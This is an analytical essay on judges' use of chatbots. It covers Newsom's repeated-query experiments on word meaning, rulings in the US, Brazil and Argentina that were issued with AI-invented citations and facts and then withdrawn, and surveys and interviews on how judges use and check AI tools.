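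Judge Newsom's idea of asking chatbots began with *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). A landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline, digging a pit for it, walling the sides and finishing the edge in wood. After someone was injured on it, he wanted his insurer to cover the claim under a policy that covered "landscaping". Newsom asked chatbots whether the work qualified, and their answers suggested that it did, according to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication.

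The landscaper lost anyway, because in his insurance application he had denied doing "any recreational or playground equipment construction". That settled the case whatever "landscaping" means, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*. Newsom joined the court's opinion in full, and wrote a separate opinion to show how he had thought through a question the court did not need to answer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"* excerpts that opinion. Justia's *Circuit Judge Proposes Using AI-Powered LLMs to Interpret Legal Texts* lists his advice to others, including trying several prompts and models, keeping a record of them, and considering the period the usage comes from.

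He followed some of this advice himself three months later. Joseph Deleon had robbed a shop cashier at gunpoint in about a minute, apparently without touching anyone. The sentencing guidelines add two levels to a robbery's seriousness if the robber "physically restrained" a victim. Rosenbaum (2024), in *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*, explained for the court that its earlier decisions counted as physical restraint any conduct that left the victim no choice but to comply. The court upheld the sentence because it had to follow those decisions, though all three judges thought they were wrong.

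No reputable dictionary Newsom knew of defined the whole phrase "physically restrained". Rosenbaum had looked up the two words separately and combined the definitions. Newsom thought this worked well enough here but would fail for a phrase like "white noise", so he asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for the phrase's ordinary meaning. It described limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device such as handcuffs. The answer matched what he already believed, which made him wary of relying on it. He put the same question to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got much the same answer.

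Newsom then asked Claude the same question again, and the wording changed. This worried him, since a printed dictionary does not change its definitions between two readings, so he ran what he called a little experiment, asking the models the same question repeatedly. The answers shared a common core, according to *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He came to see the small differences as a merit, because ordinary people would also define the phrase in slightly different words.

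Of all the judges discussed here, Newsom left the best record. He named the models, printed the questions and answers, sought a second opinion and reported a result that troubled him. Anyone can repeat what he did. His method also guards against the mistake of treating a single random answer as the model's typical answer.

The more times a judge repeats a question, the more likely an inconsistency is to show up. If a model gives a materially different answer one time in ten, ten repetitions will still all agree about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). With 20 repetitions, the number Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used on appeal cases, the chance falls to about 12%. Repetition also cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. Asking other models helps less than it seems to, because developers train them on much of the same text.

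Newsom's comparison with a survey of ordinary people is less convincing. When a thousand people define a phrase, the spread of their answers measures how far they disagree, but the spread of a model's answers depends heavily on its temperature setting. A developer could nearly eliminate it by lowering the temperature, without changing how much English speakers disagree.

Small changes of wording can also matter to a lawyer. Claude's first answer gave the example of confining someone to a specific space, "like a locked room", while its second mentioned only a limited space. The trial judge had found that Deleon's gun "restrained the victim to the space where he was standing", which fits the second version better. A prosecutor could have used the second answer, although it also described direct physical intervention, which favours Deleon. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether pointing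 a gun is enough. Rosenbaum counted at least five that require more and four others that, like her own, apply the rule broadly. Their dispute is over whether the phrase fits a particular kind of robbery, and a definition alone leaves much of that question open.

The chatbots' answers could not affect Deleon's sentence because the precedents had already determined it. They could matter later, since Newsom offered them as support when he urged the full court to reconsider those precedents. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) notes that he still wants language models to complement the usual tools of interpretation, not replace them.

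### Common knowledge, estimates and summaries

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals disagreed about what a chatbot's answer can prove. A trial court had convicted a woman of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F day with the windows slightly open. The majority found too little evidence of harm and reversed. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows a hot car is dangerous for a dog. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful, and it answered firmly that it was. He also tried the facts of an older case about a dog left out in the cold and got a less definite answer, which suggested that the chatbot did not call every such situation harmful.

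The majority doubted that ChatGPT was a good guide to common knowledge, and this seems right. A model learns from veterinary advice as well as casual conversation, so it can correctly answer questions that most people could not. Deahl's comparison between the two dogs was a sensible control, but it tested whether the model could tell the situations apart, while the legal question was what ordinary people know. He cited ChatGPT's answer in dissent, and it did not affect the outcome. Judge John Howard wrote separately to praise his colleagues for using the tool as an aid and making the decision themselves.

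In a 2024 dispute before the Gelderland district court in the Netherlands, a homeowner complained that a neighbour's building work shaded his solar panels. To estimate the loss, the judge needed to know how long panels from 2009 last and what electricity costs. With help from ChatGPT, the judge put the lifespan at 25 to 30 years and used the midpoint, 27.5. This seemingly harmless lookup could directly affect the compensation, because each extra year of life adds another year of lost electricity. An expert or a manufacturer's data sheet could have supplied the lifespan, and the parties could then have challenged the source.

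In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the UK tax tribunal summarised documents with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides to its members. The dispute was about which documents the tax authority had to disclose, and he decided it from written submissions without a hearing. He wrote that he had treated the summaries as a first draft, had satisfied himself that they were accurate and had not used AI for legal research. He said the case suited this approach, noting that he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. His explanation is a good model of judicial disclosure, but the decision does not include the summaries, so a reader cannot tell whether they omitted something.

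### Who had decided before asking

The table sorts the cases by the five uses described earlier. "By his account" means that the main evidence is the judge's own statement or the order of the ruling.

| Case | Use | Chatbot | Decided before asking? | Could the answer have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelderland, 2024 | Fact | ChatGPT | No | Yes, the amount of compensation |
| *Ross*, 2025 | Fact, as evidence of common knowledge | ChatGPT | Unclear | No, the judge dissented |
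| *Snell*, 2024 | Word meaning | ChatGPT and others | No | No, the insurance application settled it |
| *Deleon*, 2024 | Word meaning | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repeated queries | He had a view, and precedent fixed the result | No |
| Chitkara, 2023 | Law | ChatGPT | Yes, by his account | Not if that account is right |
| Padilla, 2023 | Law and outcome | ChatGPT 3.5 | Yes, by his account | Unlikely, given the precedent |
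| Munir, 2023 | Law and outcome | GPT-4 | Yes, by his account | Not if that account is right |
| *Evans*, 2025 | Summary | Copilot Chat | No | Possibly, through an omission |

The judges who asked about the law or the outcome, the uses ranked most influential, all reported that they had already decided. The answers could most clearly have affected the result when a judge wanted a number or a summary. One explanation is that judges are careful and ask a chatbot about the outcome only when the answer can no longer affect it. Another is that the disclosed cases are unrepresentative, because a judge who asked a chatbot whether to grant bail and then followed its answer would have good reason not to mention it. Published rulings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

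The rulings also provide little proof of when the judge consulted the chatbot. The order of paragraphs shows how the judge chose to present the reasoning, and a judge who consulted ChatGPT first could easily put it last. Chitkara's order came out nearly five weeks after the hearing and gives no date for the query. The Colombian court made the validity of Padilla's ruling depend on his having decided before he consulted ChatGPT, which gave other judges a reason to present their own reasoning first.

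If a judge decides a case before consulting a chatbot and doesn't change the decision afterwards, the chatbot can't affect the result. But none of the three judges who reported deciding first described an answer that made him reconsider anything, so their cases don't show a chatbot providing a useful second opinion. Filing a dated note of the provisional decision with the complete chatbot exchange would let an appeal court see whether the judge had really decided first and whether anything changed after the chatbot answered.

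## Rulings issued with AI errors, and who found them

The judges who printed their chatbot exchanges chose to reveal them. In the five cases below, from the United States, Brazil and Argentina, people learned of or suspected the AI use only because a ruling contained text that should not have been there.

### An intern's research in New Jersey

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey refused a request by CorMedix, a drug company, to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against it. The shareholders alleged that executives had misled investors about the chances of US approval for a product that prevents catheter infections. An intern had used ChatGPT to do legal research for the ruling.

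Much of the dispute was about whether the executives had acted with *scienter*, which here means that they knew their statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the errors that CorMedix's lawyer later listed. According to the ruling, the court in *Dang v. Amarin* (2024) had applied a doctrine that presumes executives know about problems with a company's main product, but that court had rejected the argument and dismissed the suit. The ruling also cited *In re Intelligroup* (2007) as holding executives responsible for certifications they had signed, but the court had dismissed that suit as well. The ruling described a third case as a 2021 New York decision about revealing internal emails. The nearest match was a 2025 New Jersey decision that reached the opposite result and did not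 discuss emails. The lawyer also found five quotations that did not appear in the cases cited for them, and two statements attributed to CorMedix or its chief executive that the shareholders had never accused them of making.

Checking only that the cases existed would not have been enough. *Dang* and *Intelligroup* are real, and someone had to read them to see that their outcomes were the opposite of those given in the ruling.

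All three misreported cases favoured the shareholders, who won. If such errors were equally likely to favour either side, all three would favour the winner one time in eight, so this could easily be chance. It could also be a framing effect if the intern asked ChatGPT for cases that supported the shareholders, but Neals has not said what the intern typed.

Neals (2025) explained what went wrong in a letter of 20 October 2025 to the director of the office that administers the federal courts, answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. He wrote that the intern, a law student, had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, though he had communicated the ban only verbally. The law school banned it too. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review,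 including citation-checking software whose results the law clerks verify. This early draft reached the docket, the court's official file of the case, before any of that review.

The ban failed because nobody noticed the intern breaking it, and nobody carried out the review, which might have caught every error. Neals does not explain how an early draft was docketed or say whether he had read it. If he had not, it was docketed without even the judge's own approval, the minimal safeguard that Baum and Laux compare to a gate.

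CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to the judge on 22 July, but he was probably not the first to notice the errors. In an extract from his letter in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion "After Lawyers Complained That [It] Contained … Made-Up Quotes"* (2025), he mentions that lawyers had already raised the same problems in a parallel suit over another company, Outlook Therapeutics. ABA Journal describes a suit against a drug company in which the shareholders' lawyers had cited Neals's ruling and agreed to withdraw the citation after their opponents pointed out errors. The false statements of law had reached a second case in about three weeks.

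Neals withdrew the ruling the day after Lichtman's letter, in a short order that described it as "entered in error" without explaining how it happened. He issued a replacement opinion, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025), on 19 August and again refused to dismiss the suit. In a footnote, he admitted that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but did not mention AI. The unchanged result is only weak evidence that the decision did not need the false authorities, because the same judge was revisiting a conclusion he had already published.

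### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

On Sunday 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal district court in southern Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. One of his law clerks had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web to answer questions, to compile public information from the docket. Many courts consider this kind of summarising and drafting less risky than legal research.

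The resulting order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the order relied on nonexistent declarations by those four people. It also described harm at three universities that the plaintiffs had never alleged, and stated, with no support in the record, that Jackson State University had told its staff not to discuss gender theory or systemic racism.

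The next day, the Associated Press (2025) repeated the Jackson State claim as one of the judge's reasons for siding with the plaintiffs. A reporter would have had to search the court file to discover that the claim had no basis, and few people check a federal judge's findings that way.

Lawyers on both sides saw the errors, according to the Magnolia Tribune, a Mississippi news site. After consulting the plaintiffs, the state attorney general's office asked Wingate on 22 July to clarify or correct the order. He replaced it the next day and kept the law blocked. The new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, although its signature was dated 22 July, and the original was no longer on the public docket.

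The state then asked him to restore the original and explain what had happened. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he declined on 1 August, calling the errors clerical and adding, "No further explanation is warranted." In a letter of 21 October, Wingate (2025) disclosed that his clerk had used Perplexity. He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning. But the order had used the supposed events at Jackson State as evidence that the law was already doing harm, and a court must consider harm when deciding an emergency request to block a law. The false claim was therefore part of the reasoning, even if the result would have been the same without it.

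Wingate's explanation is otherwise close to Neals's. An early draft reached the docket without the usual review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". He mentions no policy on his staff's use of AI, but he may have had one. Both chambers issued rulings with errors because nobody reviewed the drafts.

Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and has all cited cases printed and attached. The second clerk could have caught the errors in his order by comparing it with the file. The printouts would have helped Neals more than Wingate, because most of the errors reported in Wingate's order concerned the parties, the evidence and the statute, not earlier cases. Neals put his ban in writing, so it is harder to misunderstand, but that doesn't make it easier to enforce.

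Both judges said they removed the flawed rulings from the public docket partly to stop people, including those without lawyers, from relying on them. That is a good reason, but a notice on the first page would have served the same purpose and kept the evidence of the errors public. Wingate's original is still in the public file only because it is attached to a later motion.

The errors in Wingate's order took two days to find, but their cause took three months to establish. The lawyers who complained to Neals had not mentioned AI either, and an unnamed person who spoke to reporters gave the first public account of his intern's role. Official confirmation in both cases came only after Grassley wrote to the judges on 6 October. Losing parties can point out an error, but they usually cannot make a judge explain it.

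### Invented precedents in Georgia and Brazil

A judge can also issue chatbot text even if no one in chambers used a chatbot. American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side's lawyer drafted, and this seems to have happened in a Georgia divorce case.

The husband obtained a divorce in 2022 after publishing a notice instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, who had moved to Texas. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

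Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. The best evidence is that Lynch had already cited the same two cases when she opposed the wife's request. The cases therefore probably went from her court filing into a proposed order, which the judge then signed. The appeal court, which cannot hear new evidence, did not determine who or what had inserted the cases.

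The court also did not go as far as finding that AI had invented the fake citations, though it clearly suspected this. One of its reasons was that 11 of the 15 citations in Lynch's appeal brief, or 73%, were fake or irrelevant. It thought this consistent with research in which chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT 3.5, gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. This reason is poor because the research measured something different, and a careless or dishonest lawyer could produce the same percentage without AI. The better reason is the number of fakes, some of which appeared even in a brief replying to a complaint about fakes.

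The skipped check was an easy one, since anyone with a legal database could have looked up two citations in a few minutes. The wife did the checking instead and raised the fake cases when she asked for permission to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024) granted permission on 18 July 2024, but the court did not cancel the order until 30 June 2025. She therefore had to live with a visibly defective order for more than eleven months. The court sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow. (American courts have penalised lawyers for invented citations since at least *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.)

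The fake cases ended up helping the wife. She had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption by showing that neither case existed. Her argument would have been harder if the order had cited real cases that did not support it.

In an earlier Brazilian case, Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the state of Acre, signed a decision that attributed non-existent rulings to the Superior Court of Justice, one of the country's highest courts. The losing lawyer spotted them and reported the case to the regional inspectorate of the federal courts, according to *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT* (Neri, 2023). The inspector responded on 31 October with a notice to judges, *Circular Coger 33* (Guedes, 2023). The national body that oversees Brazil's courts then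 summoned Rodrigues to explain himself. According to the news agency AFP, he said that a "trusted advisor" had written the decision with AI help, and the authorities called it the first such case in the country.

### A sentence left behind in Chubut

On 4 June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of breaking into a flat and stealing cash, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The prosecution relied heavily on neighbours' security cameras. A police officer had recognised the man and his car in the footage, and an expert had compared the images with photographs of both. The defence wanted this evidence excluded. It argued that nobody had shown it proper records of how police copied the footage, and that the date on the expert's report did not match the date the defence had been given for the examination.

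The judge rejected both objections in part IV of his ruling. A line just above that part translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The defence appealed on other grounds, and neither side mentioned the line. The three appeal judges found it themselves, 133 days after the conviction, while reading the reasons they had to review. Their ruling, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025), annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

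Two months before the conviction, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had approved binding rules for judges who use AI. Its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) require a person to check AI output before and after using it, and prohibit judges from delegating decisions to it. Judge Carina Estefanía thought the stray line proved a lack of proper supervision, because a judge who had reread the page would have deleted it. The line is good evidence that he did not proofread carefully, but it does not show how much thought he had given to the objections beforehand.

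Judge Martín Zacchino said the trial judge might have worked out his own answer and asked a chatbot to tidy the wording, or might have entered the facts and let the chatbot devise the answer. The word "re-edited" fits the first, more innocent explanation. But the trial judge had named neither the tool nor his instructions to it, so the appeal judges could not tell which he had done. Zacchino also objected to the words "without citations", because readers need the sources to check the reasoning.

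In a footnote, Zacchino recorded what may be the more serious mistake, that part IV described the video as "presented and played" at the trial when the prosecution had never played it. The defence complained on appeal that nobody had shown the footage. Only someone who knew what had happened at the trial could notice this error, whereas anyone who could read Spanish could see that the line above part IV did not belong there.

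The prosecutors challenged the annulment and won. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, issued on 13 March 2026, restored the conviction for the time being and sent the appeal to a new panel. Under the province's criminal procedure code, an irregularity invalidates a ruling only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The Superior Tribunal found neither. It held that an appeal court may review the reasons a judge gives, but not how the judge arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, so judges need not account for the materials they used. The AI rules remain binding, but breaking them is a disciplinary matter and does not by itself invalidate a ruling.

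There are good reasons to keep judges' deliberation secret. Judges have always drawn on textbooks and conversations with colleagues without listing them all, and an appeal court can test a bad argument wherever it came from. But the highest court also requires human control over AI to be real, critical and complete before the judge issues the ruling, and by keeping deliberation secret it has largely prevented appeal courts from checking whether judges met that requirement. In T-323, the Colombian court upheld Padilla's ruling because he had decided the case before he consulted ChatGPT. An appeal court in Chubut is not allowed to ask whether a judge did so.

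The highest court does not discuss the mistaken statement about the video. The new panel still has to rule on the defence's original objections to the evidence.

### Who noticed

| Ruling | Who supplied the faulty text | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | Intern using ChatGPT | Opposing lawyers, probably in another suit first | 22 days at most | Withdrawn and replaced, same result |
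| Wingate, Mississippi | Law clerk using Perplexity | Lawyers on both sides | 2 days at most | Replaced, same result |
| *Shahid*, Georgia | Apparently the husband's lawyer, with AI suspected | The losing party | Unclear, but the order stood for over 11 months | Cancelled, new hearing |
| Rodrigues, Brazil | Adviser using ChatGPT | The losing lawyer | Unclear | Inquiry into the judge |
| Esquel, Chubut | Trial judge using an unidentified chatbot | Appeal judges | 133 days | Annulled, then annulment reversed |

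Lawyers or parties caught four of the five errors, and an appeal court caught the other. The judges who issued the rulings did not find any of the errors first, and neither did the press, which repeated a false finding in the Mississippi case.

The public record doesn't show how often judges catch AI errors, because when chambers find an invented case in a draft, they delete it and nobody else hears of it. The American federal cases also don't show how well chambers review works, because by both judges' accounts nobody had reviewed those drafts. They do show that a rule requiring review doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

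The cases also don't all involve a judge directly supervising a chatbot. In four of them, someone other than the judge seems to have supplied the text. Neals says the intern concealed the use of ChatGPT. A judge in that position has to supervise the person who should be checking the chatbot's output, and may not know that a chatbot was used. On Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, a judge who doesn't know this lacks epistemic access, the knowledge needed to recognise the risk. The practical response is to check every draft as if a chatbot might have written it, including drafts from the parties' lawyers.

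The people who caught the errors had a reason to look. A losing lawyer already knows the file and reads the ruling for grounds for complaint. CorMedix was represented by a large law firm, and Mississippi by its attorney general's office. Someone without a lawyer may have neither a database to look up a citation nor the confidence to tell a judge that a case does not exist. These five cases therefore probably overrepresent parties with good lawyers, and errors in rulings against unrepresented people may go unnoticed more often.

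### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors in these rulings are much harder to find than others. Invented citations are the easiest. A reader who knows nothing about the dispute can search for the case name and number in minutes, and there is no respectable explanation for citing a case that does not exist. Misreported cases like those in Neals's ruling take longer to catch because someone has to read the real decision. Invented facts like those in Wingate's order are obvious to the parties but very hard for outsiders to spot.

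A skewed summary is much harder to detect. In the hypothetical bail case, suppose a clerk's chatbot summary leaves out the hearings the man attended, and the judge relies on it and orders detention. Citation-checking software finds nothing wrong, because every citation is correct. The defence lawyer may well notice that the ruling ignores those hearings, but judges often discount evidence, so the lawyer will probably assume that the judge knew about them and gave them little weight. If the lawyer appeals, the higher court will give the judge's view of the facts the usual deference, and still nobody will have discovered that the judge never saw the missing evidence.

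Reasoning borrowed from a chatbot can be even harder to detect. The argument may be sound and cite real law, yet still be one the judge would not have reached alone. If a judge adopted one of the opposite but defensible answers from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the ruling would contain no error, even though asking the same question again could have produced an answer favoring the other side. A reader without the chatbot's record has little chance of discovering this. In Esquel, Estefanía admitted that she and her colleagues would never have known about the AI if the trial judge had deleted one line.

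Software meant to recognise AI-written prose would not solve the problem. Zacchino relied partly on style, remarking that the stray line's "neutral" Spanish was typical of chatbots, but he also had the line's content to go on. Even a perfect detector would show only who had written the words, but the appeal judges in Esquel needed to know whether the judge had asked a chatbot for the argument or had it polish a finished one.

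Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of error is. Suppose that 1,000 rulings contain an invented citation and another 1,000 rest on a summary that left out something important. If readers discover 60% of the invented citations and 1% of the bad summaries, the public record will contain 600 invented citations and 10 bad summaries. Invented citations would seem sixty times as common, even though the two errors were equally frequent. The real discovery rates are unknown, and there is no obvious way to estimate them from published rulings for skewed summaries and borrowed reasoning.

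The distortion may grow as the tools improve. Chatbots connected to legal databases invent fewer cases, but they can still misuse real ones or leave things out. If courts measure their oversight by the number of fake citations discovered, they may take a drop in that number as a sign that judges are checking more carefully, even if judges are checking less.

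## What judges say in surveys and interviews about their use

The rulings discussed so far come from judges who chose to mention a chatbot or whose chambers made a visible mistake. Surveys and interviews can also reach judges whose AI use hasn't become public, but they depend on what judges remember, know and are willing to admit.

### A random sample of US federal judges

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). On 2 December 2025, the researchers emailed a five-minute questionnaire to 502 judges chosen at random from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges in the US federal courts. By 19 December, 112 (22.3%) had answered. Linna believes this is the first random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.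 His co-authors include Xavier Rodriguez, the judge who tried out AI on his own election ruling.

Of those who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one at least weekly, including 5.4% who used one daily. Another 19.6% used one monthly and 19.6% rarely. The most popular tool was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a commercial database of statutes and cases.

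| Tool | Type | Ever used for judicial work | Used weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research | Legal AI tool | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose chatbot | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel | Legal AI tool | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | General-purpose chatbot | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | General-purpose chatbot | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Lexis+ AI or Protégé | Legal AI tool | 8.1% | 1.8% |

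Few judges used general-purpose chatbots regularly. Of the 32 who had used ChatGPT, 19 did so rarely, five weekly and none daily.

Legal research was the most common task, reported by 30.0% of the 110 judges who answered this question, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only two judges had AI draft documents that are filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions", though the researchers do not say what those two answers meant.

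Some judges gave inconsistent answers. When asked about tasks, 51% of respondents ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these fifteen made a mistake or use the tools very little. Some judges may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, since the questionnaire did not define the term. About half of respondents use AI at work according to the question about tasks, and about three fifths according to the question about tools.

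The judges also answered for their staff, and 39.8% said others in chambers used AI for legal research. Some said they didn't know. The researchers think judges are more likely to underreport their staff's use than to overreport it. Judge Neals, for example, would presumably have underreported it before his intern's errors were discovered.

A third of the judges surveyed permit AI in chambers (25.9%) or permit and encourage it (7.4%). Another 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, 20.4% prohibit it and 24.1% have no official policy. Judges in different categories may have nearly the same rules. One judge who encourages AI bans its use to generate the content of orders and opinions, while one who prohibits it lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research.

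Court administrators had offered no AI training to 45.5% of the judges, and another 15.7% weren't sure whether they had been offered any. About three quarters of those who remembered an offer attended the training. Among district judges, who include Neals and Wingate, only 16.7% had attended any training.

### Who stayed silent and who may have shaded the truth

With 112 answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. This covers only chance variation from random sampling, not *non-response bias*, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Picking names at random doesn't prevent this bias, because the judges choose whether to reply.

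Nonresponse could change the result substantially. Sixty-nine respondents had used AI, and 390 invited judges never replied. If none of the 390 had used it, the share of invited judges who had would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but if the judges who didn't reply used AI at half the rate of respondents, the share would be about 38%, and the headline "most judges have used AI" would be wrong. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or users may have been less willing to. Some non-users clearly wanted to be counted, since four of the 112 responses were emails from judges who said only that they did not use AI.

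*Social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, may have affected the responses. The questionnaire went out about six weeks after Neals and Wingate had explained their errors to the Senate, and several judges alluded to such cases in their comments. One wrote that after publishing an opinion with invented citations, "I'd have to give serious consideration to resigning." A judge who feels this way has a reason to understate AI use, even in a confidential survey. Others might overstate it to seem up to date. But judges have reason only to overstate how much they check AI output, because admitting that they skipped checking would not make them look better.

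The survey shows almost nothing about appeal judges like Newsom, because only six of the 51 invited replied. Three of the six had no official AI policy. Even if the six were a random sample, the share of all 177 appeal judges without one could be anywhere from about 11% to 89%.

### Brazil and the UNESCO figure

In May 2024, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, sent a questionnaire to all 18,464 judges. According to the CNJ's report, *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, 1,681 judges (9.1%) answered, and 49.4% of them had used generative AI. That figure includes private use, and the CNJ estimates that only about one in six had used it professionally. Nearly all users had tried ChatGPT, and three quarters mainly used free versions of the tools.

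The CNJ's sample could be biased toward judges who are curious about AI, because they are more likely than other judges to open a questionnaire about it. The CNJ argues that its sample is free of selection bias because the respondents resembled Brazilian judges generally in age and gender, but judges of the same age and gender can differ in how curious they are about AI.

Justen (2026) reports that 45.8% of Brazilian courts and judicial councils use generative AI. The figure comes from a survey of institutions, and CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025) shows that IT staff submitted 79% of the answers and judges 4%.

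In a 2023 survey by UNESCO (2024), 44% of "judicial operators" used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, and only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. The 44% is the most widely quoted international figure, but it covers prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, as Tse (2024) notes in *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments*. According to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, the survey had just over 500 respondents in 96 countries, or about five per country. In 2026, UNDP's *Asia-Pacific risks widening justice gaps* still quoted the 44% in the present tense.

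| Survey | Who answered | When | Reported use | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaitley and colleagues | 112 US federal judges, invited at random | December 2025 | 61.6% | Any listed AI tool, for judicial work |
| CNJ | 1,681 Brazilian judges, from an invitation to all | May–June 2024 | 49.4% | Generative AI for any purpose, including private |
| UNESCO | Over 500 judges, prosecutors and lawyers | 2023 | 44% | AI tools such as ChatGPT, for work |

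The three percentages look like a rising trend, but they count different people doing different things.

### What judges say about checking

Jaitley and colleagues did not ask judges how they check AI output, so their evidence on this comes from comments some judges volunteered. One judge requires independent verification of everything AI produces. Another makes citing an invented case "a terminable offense" for staff. These rules mainly target false citations, which are the easiest errors to find. Fewer comments dealt with omissions. One judge already worried about glossing over "some nuance" when editing human employees' work, and expected AI to multiply the risk.

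The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes hour-long interviews that researchers held with 13 American state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All 13 used AI, which is unsurprising because the researchers had looked for early adopters. All insisted that judges must remain "the deciders". Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* adds that several treat AI like an intern and ask it only questions whose general answer they already know. This makes wrong answers much easier to recognise, but it also means the judges learn less from correct ones.

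Several of the 13 had stopped using AI for legal research because verifying the results took as much time as the tool saved. Cortés González feared this outcome in Colombia. Their decision to stop is better evidence that they checked the results than a promise to verify everything, since a judge who skimmed the answers would have saved time.

Some judges in the federal survey described the opposite habit of turning to AI on subjects they know least about. When one chambers lacks background knowledge in an area, it uses AI as a "jumping off point." In another, staff get a first summary of an unfamiliar legal issue from AI before they research the issue on standard databases. That research should expose an invented case, but it may not correct a lopsided summary, because the summary affects what staff search for.

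Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, considers this kind of slant harder to detect than a false citation. In *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026), she gives the example of asking for a legal framework for an employment discrimination case. The answer may lean towards employers because the larger firms that defend them publish more. She therefore asks for contrary views, or tells the tool to first ask her questions that might expose her own bias. For procedural questions, she has uploaded the relevant rules and instructed the tool to cite one in every answer or say it doesn't know. She can easily look up a cited rule, but it is much harder to establish whether her other prompts produce a balanced framework, and she describes no test of this.

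Braswell discussed the 13 interviews at a webinar, and Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* also summarises them. The Laboratory's account mentions a risk of "shadow use", in which people hide their use of AI for fear of sanctions. If shadow use is common, surveys will miss some of it too.

In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen report three hour-long discussions in 2025 with 12 UK judges: five Supreme Court justices, one Court of Appeal judge, five High Court judges and one county court judge. Some had found errors by asking chatbots about cases they knew. One received invented citations and a summary that reversed the outcome of a real case. The judge called this "quite dangerous" because the answer would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know it was wrong. Another tried Copilot on a group of documents and would not trust it to summarise anything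 unfamiliar.

The twelve judges wanted to hand over different tasks to AI. One judge described setting out the facts as "extremely tedious" on appeal, where a lower court has already found them, but the judges saw finding those facts at trial as human work. One was certain that AI could save 10% of the judge's time by reading the paperwork and suggesting "what the right answer is". The judge would then see the AI's answer before forming a view, and that order did more damage in Agudo and colleagues' experiment.

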